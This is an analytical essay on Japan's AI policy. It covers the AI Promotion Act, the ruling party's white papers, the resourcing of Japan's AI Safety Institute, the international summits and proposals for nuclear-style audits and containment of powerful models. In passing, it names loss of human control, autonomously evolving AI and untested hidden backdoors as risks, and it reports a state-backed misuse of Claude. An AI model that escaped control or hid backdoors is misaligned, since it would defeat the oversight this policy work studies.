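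In the 2026 white paper, Taira's subcommittee also made a more general request, asking the Cabinet Office to examine "more effective and appropriate measures, including penalties" for bad-faith operators that do not comply with requests under Article 16. The members mainly feared that if something went badly wrong with an AI system, Japan would know less than the United States, Europe and China, whose governments have broad legal authority. They also criticised the habit of starting work on a law only after a serious accident, and said there were few effective ways to deal with AI problems that existing law does not cover.

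MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* has the direction right in its headline, but the party's request is quite limited. The party asked for a study of penalties and told the Cabinet Office to make active use of Article 16 as it stands in the meantime. The penalties would apply only to companies that refuse to cooperate with an inquiry, so a company that released a dangerous model but answered every question about it would not face them.

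Ikegai, one of the 2024 drafters, was also in the working group for the 2026 paper, so he may have influenced the return to hard law. The white paper itself cites newer concerns, especially the spread of AI agents and of models that can find unknown software flaws by themselves.

### Middle course or light touch

In June 2026 Taira told a conference near Tokyo that Japan had deliberately avoided the EU's stricter approach. *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), by the conference's organiser, Boston Global Forum, paraphrases his remarks, so the exact wording may not be his. The claim is still odd, because Japan's approach to regulation is halfway between Europe's and America's. By his account, the policy had attracted six to seven trillion yen of investment in data centres. Companies also choose sites for their electricity, land and nearby customers, so we cannot tell from this figure how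 much the rules mattered.

Much other evidence shows that Japan chose the light-touch end. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) says the Act does not require companies to disclose information or explain how their systems reach decisions, which limits enforcement of its principles. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* reports that 455.9 billion yen of the 502.7 billion yen draft AI budget for the 2026 fiscal year was for strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the law as an "innovation-first" blueprint, though it also treats the Act as a significant move away from relying on guidelines alone.

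Those who see Japan as taking a middle course can point out that its AI companies are still subject to laws on personal data, copyright and particular industries, and that Article 16 gives officials a recognised way to begin inquiries. They can also argue that Japan has been consistent. The council member who praised the lack of penalties said that rules abroad had swung like a pendulum while Japan had held steady. This slightly overstates Japan's steadiness, because the government considered hard law in 2024 and dropped the idea within a year. But Japanese companies have not had to comply with a strict law that the government then dismantled.

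The comparison also depends on the European and American positions, both of which have changed since Taira's team described them. European leaders began to worry that they had gone too far with regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to cut bureaucracy. The EU still kept its AI Act, and by May 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party described it as in operation. Europe still places far more formal duties on developers than Japan does.

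US policy is harder to classify. In May 2026 Taira's subcommittee described the United States as deregulating, which matched the White House's stated policy. The next month an executive order set out a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the day of Taira's speech, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

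Japan may now have lighter rules for the most powerful models than either the EU or the United States, the two places it is supposed to connect. The EU can fine a developer, and the US government has shown that it can take a model off the market. If a developer ignored a request under Article 16, Japan's Cabinet Office could advise the company again and tell the public what it knew, but it could take stronger action only if the company had broken another law.

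## The AI safety summits, Japan's safety institute and Taira's call for rules that include China

Japan's government has little legal power over foreign AI developers, so its influence on the most powerful models depends largely on diplomacy and technical skill. On 14 December 2023, soon after the G7 finished the Hiroshima rules, the Liberal Democratic Party's digital headquarters issued an urgent recommendation asking for more diplomacy and technical skill. It argued that governments elsewhere were already looking beyond rule-making. Britain had held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments had announced AI safety institutes. Agencies from 18 countries had published guidelines on building secure AI systems, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI.

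The Liberal Democratic Party wanted Japan to create its own institute quickly, with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI from across the ministries. It also asked the government to write guidelines for AI businesses based on the Hiroshima code, and to work towards legislation to make sure companies complied. In the April white paper, Taira's team had only asked the government to examine whether laws might be necessary. The government published the guidelines in April 2024, but Japan did not pass a law to enforce them.

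Prime Minister Kishida ordered the institute at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council that same month, at most 17 days after the party recommended it, and it opened in February 2024. Officials were probably already planning it, since 17 days is very little time for a dozen ministries and agencies to agree on a new body. The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a set of slides from early 2026 that responds to later party proposals, traces the institute to the Bletchley summit and Kishida's order.

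### What Japan AISI can do

Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), according to its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The institute's office is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the economy ministry and the Digital Agency supervise. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO.

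The institute gives technical support to the ministries that make policy, as its deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto (2024), explained in the seminar report *AI 規制について* ("On AI Regulation"). It is not a regulator. It had 25 or 26 staff at the time, and he thought most foreign institutes had 30 to 40. It was busiest working with foreign governments and large technology companies. The staff also matched the terms in Japan's AI guidelines with those in an American risk framework, and published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming.

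Japan's safety institute has since led joint testing in an international network of safety institutes. On 29 October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods and developing tests. According to the list of meetings in the Liberal Democratic Party's 2026 white paper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to the party's digital headquarters the same day.

By early 2026 Japan AISI had 31 staff, some shared with other bodies. According to the slides, its budget was 380 million yen, from a supplementary budget. Britain's institute had more than 200 people and had started with £100 million. The Cabinet Office wrote that Japan was far behind both Britain and the United States, but its own 2024 figure for the American institute was about 30 people, so the large gap in staff is with Britain.

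In April 2026, officials wrote in the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) ("Direction for Strengthening AISI (Draft)") that the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. A national research centre had made a dataset for testing Japanese-language models, and NEC had built a tool that checks automatically for harmful output. The institute released both under its own name. It did not check models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. Foreign institutes, by contrast, had their own computing facilities and tested advanced models before release.

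### The plan to copy Britain

Taira's subcommittee tried to change this with an urgent proposal on 19 December 2025 to strengthen AISI. The members wanted the world's AI developers to give Japan AISI their most advanced models for testing before release. They asked the government to use the British institute as a benchmark and to begin by doubling AISI's staff to 60. They also wanted every ministry to lend people and AISI to be free to pay experts more than civil servants earn. They asked for the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for AISI and help provide steady funding.

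Taira was partly responsible for the problem, because as digital minister until that October he headed one of the two ministries supervising the agency that houses Japan AISI. His subcommittee described the institute's weaknesses two months after he left office. Officials from several ministries had held informal talks about it between May and July. He may therefore have pressed for changes while in office, but there is no public record of what he said.

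On 19 December, the same day the party acted, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, comparable to Britain's. The cabinet's AI Basic Plan, approved four days later, used Britain as the benchmark and called for Japan AISI to double its staff immediately. The party can't have prompted all of this in a day. On 26 November, Murakami and the Cabinet Office had briefed the subcommittee on strengthening the institute, so either side could have influenced the other. The party also asked the government to make good use of an existing supplementary budget, which provided 8.8 billion yen, about 23 times the institute's earlier figure.

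There is better evidence of influence on what happened next, because this time the government itself acknowledged it. In their April slides, Cabinet Office officials wrote that they were recruiting staff in response to both Takaichi's instructions and the party's proposal, which came from Taira's subcommittee. They had been asking ministries for people since mid-February and expected about 13. Some ministries had approached them first because of the proposal.

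The plan is still much smaller than the British model. Officials aim for 60 people in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by 2028, half of Takaichi's target. They would build the testing facilities first and later use them to test for risks such as AI helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Giving the Cabinet Office some of the responsibility would require changing the law.

### Japan at the summits

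The safety institutes grew out of a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Japan supported the main statement at each of the first three summits, but sent fairly junior politicians.

| Summit | Who represented Japan | What Japan supported |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Kishida online; a parliamentary vice-minister for communications in person | The Bletchley Declaration, with 29 signatories |
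| Seoul, May 2024 | Kishida by video message; a parliamentary vice-minister for communications in person | A ministerial statement by 27 countries |
| Paris, February 2025 | A parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs in person | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, with 64 supporters |

The Cabinet Office compared attendance by eleven participants, including China and the EU. Japan was the only one that never sent a full minister or a leader in person. This fits poorly with the claim, common in party and government documents, that Japan leads the world's AI rule-making. Japan did take its own position in Paris, where it supported the statement although the United States and Britain refused.

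Taira was digital minister at the time of the Paris summit, but he is not listed among Japan's representatives at that summit or the earlier ones. The list covers only those who officially spoke for the government, so he could have helped with preparations.

India was due to host the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with sessions on themes such as safe AI, skills and fair access to computing power. It had invited Shigeru Ishiba, who left office in October 2025. Japan also wanted to host a summit, so the Cabinet Office planned to use the New Delhi meeting to find out which other countries hoped to do so.

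### When to audit a powerful model

Taira's subcommittee published its *AI White Paper 2.0* on 19 May 2026, according to the Japanese original, the 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). Taira chaired the subcommittee and was acting head of the party's digital headquarters, according to bitbank's *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*. The subcommittee's working group consisted of seven outside experts, mostly lawyers. The paper does not show which passages come from Taira.

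The new international proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of mental work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had spoken to the members in March about the arrival of the AGI era. In the white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party asks the communications ministry to lead talks among countries on when to audit "particularly powerful models that could pose threats to society" and how to contain a model if it becomes a threat.

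The party did not choose whether audits should take place before training, just before release or after release, though the timing greatly affects what they can achieve. Before training, auditors can examine only a company's plans. Just before release, they can test what the model does, but by then the company may have used it internally for months, and thieves may have copied it. After release, an audit can still lead a company to withdraw a model from its own service, but nobody can recall copies that users have downloaded.

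One of its own examples shows the difficulty. In April 2026 it emerged that Anthropic's Mythos model could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software by itself, and Anthropic held back the model's general release. An audit just before release would have found the danger only after the model existed, and the decision to withhold it was also Anthropic's own.

The containment proposal is even less specific. It could mean cutting off some users, shutting down a data centre or hunting for stolen copies. If the model were running in California, Japan could do none of these without American help. That is a good reason to hold the talks, but Japan would start them in a weak position. Its safety institute cannot yet carry out the kind of audit whose timing Japan wants to discuss. In consultations on strengthening the institute, one person complained that officials had nowhere to work out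 Japan's position on international cooperation.

The party also wants the ministry to work with partners outside the G7, and argues that the Hiroshima process would be more effective if countries jointly built systems for risk assessment and technical audits. Such systems would address a weakness of the reporting framework, in which nobody checks whether a company's answers are true.

Digital minister Matsumoto received the party's wider policy package, Digital Nippon 2026, on 21 May, according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on “Digital Nippon 2026” from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026). The government responded more fully in the summer in *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), its draft of a second AI Basic Plan. In it, officials promised to lead international discussions on governing high-performance AI and to have Japan AISI evaluate such models. The draft shares several of the party's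 phrases, including "AI sovereignty" and "responsible agile governance". But its governance chapter does not cover when audits should take place or how to contain a dangerous model, the most original parts of the party's proposal.

In December 2025 Taira's subcommittee asked for an early AI summit in Japan without giving a year, and Takaichi ordered ministries to arrange one as soon as possible. Early in 2026 the Cabinet Office wrote that Switzerland planned to host in 2027 and that Japan was aiming for 2028 or later. So when the party called in May for a summit in fiscal 2028, it was repeating a date that officials already had in mind.

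### Taira's four risks

On 12 June 2026 Taira gave a speech near Tokyo that went beyond the white paper. The only detailed account is a paraphrase by the host, Boston Global Forum. He named four risks that no country can manage alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve autonomously, and loss of human control. According to the summary, loss of human control was the ultimate danger.

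In 2023 Taira's team worried mainly about human rights, national security and elections, and its 2024 paper mentioned uncontrollable AI only briefly. By 2026 the party was discussing containment, and Taira spoke about loss of control in a keynote speech.

Taira argued that strict rules in the West alone would create an imbalance, because developers elsewhere could carry on without them. He wanted international governance modelled on how the world learned to manage nuclear weapons, and he insisted that China take part. Japan would contribute through efforts such as the Hiroshima process.

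The argument is strongest for biological weapons and loss of control, where a single reckless developer could harm everyone. It is weaker as a reason to delay rules at home, because a Western country that tests its own models reduces the danger from them whatever China does. If every country waited for the others, China and the United States could each block any rules by refusing to join.

### What a nuclear model would have to check

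Nuclear governance works partly because inspectors have physical things to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. These materials are hard to produce, and inspectors can measure them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, capped deployed warheads and allowed inspectors to visit bases.

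A trained AI model is a file, so unlike uranium it can be copied. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chips used for training, which only a few companies make. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. An inspectorate could count the chips and ask what they were being used for. But inspectors couldn't tell from the number of chips what a model can do, as DeepSeek's cheap but capable model showed.

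Inspectors would also need different methods for each of Taira's risks. They could test whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons if the developer gave them access. They would have to monitor research inside the companies to find out whether AI systems were improving themselves. There is no agreed test for loss of control, so a treaty on it would have to begin with scientific research on how to test for it.

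The political bargain would be difficult too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep their weapons while the other members give them up. An AI treaty closely modeled on it would leave the most powerful models to the United States and China, and Japan would probably be among the countries that agreed not to have them. That would be hard to reconcile with the white paper's aim of keeping Japan from depending too much on any one country or company.

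Nuclear governance is also faltering. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The centre thinks the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers". It is more hopeful about limited agreements on the use of AI in nuclear systems, and has started a project to find some that Beijing might accept.

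American and Chinese security experts made proposals of this limited kind in September 2026. They were part of a dialogue that informs official discussions, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They feared that an AI system might interfere with nuclear command or launch a military cyber operation, leaving one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. They proposed keeping AI away from nuclear systems, requiring human control of serious cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents, as The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports.

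The experts could build on a principle that Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in November 2024, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). A hotline would be the easiest part of the nuclear model to copy, because it needs no inspectors and both sides want to avoid an accidental war. It would help with Taira's first risk, cyberattacks, but do little about a company that loses control of its own model.

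Some campaigners want to go much further. In July 2026 a conference of Nobel laureates in Rome called on governments and companies to slow AI development so that they could verify and evaluate it, and also called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic took part. Akira Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese anti-nuclear campaigner, wrote in *AIと核兵器* ("AI and Nuclear Weapons") that controlling both technologies could give divided governments a reason to talk. He may be right, but such talks can continue for years without leading to inspections of data centres.

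### How China could take part

The call to include China appears to be Taira's own. In the white paper's section on international cooperation, his subcommittee asks for partners outside the G7 but does not mention China. The government's draft plan emphasizes like-minded countries, South-East Asia and the developing world. Neither text excludes China or commits Japan to the proposal Taira made three weeks after the white paper came out.

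The Hiroshima process would be an awkward way to bring China in. The G7 wrote the rules without China, and under the code, developers are not supposed to undermine democratic values. Chinese companies cannot use the reporting framework because the OECD's rule on eligible countries excludes China, though the OECD could change the rule. China could also join the Friends Group, but this would be a diplomatic gesture and would not give anyone access to Chinese models.

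In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai and called for AI governance under the United Nations. Liao Fan, who heads an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in September 2026 for shared security rules centred on the UN and criticised exclusive technology blocs, according to ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026). Liao is a scholar writing in a state newspaper, so his article is not a negotiating position, but it suggests that China would be more willing to help write new rules than to sign those of the G7.

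On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, heard from representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI on the risks of AI and the need for international standards, as the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper reported in *ＡＩ企業代表「国際基準作りを」* (2026). The Council can bring the main powers together, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

Trust is the larger problem. The Cabinet Office's slides describe an attack in September 2025 in which, according to Anthropic, a group backed by the Chinese government used Claude to carry out most of a spying operation. Machine-translated notes of the livestream *Takahiro Yasuno x Digital Minister Taira* record worries that Beijing could read data sent to DeepSeek, and that Chinese products could end up controlling Japanese railways and power plants. The notes do not make clear who raised these worries. Supporters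 of Taira's idea can answer that countries make arms agreements with rivals because they do not trust them, but such agreements depend on inspection, which is the hardest part of the nuclear model to apply to AI.

A summit in Japan is probably the most realistic opportunity to involve China in making rules. China sent a vice-minister to Bletchley Park and a vice-premier to Paris, and a summit host can invite countries outside the G7. In early 2026 the Cabinet Office had not yet decided which countries to invite.
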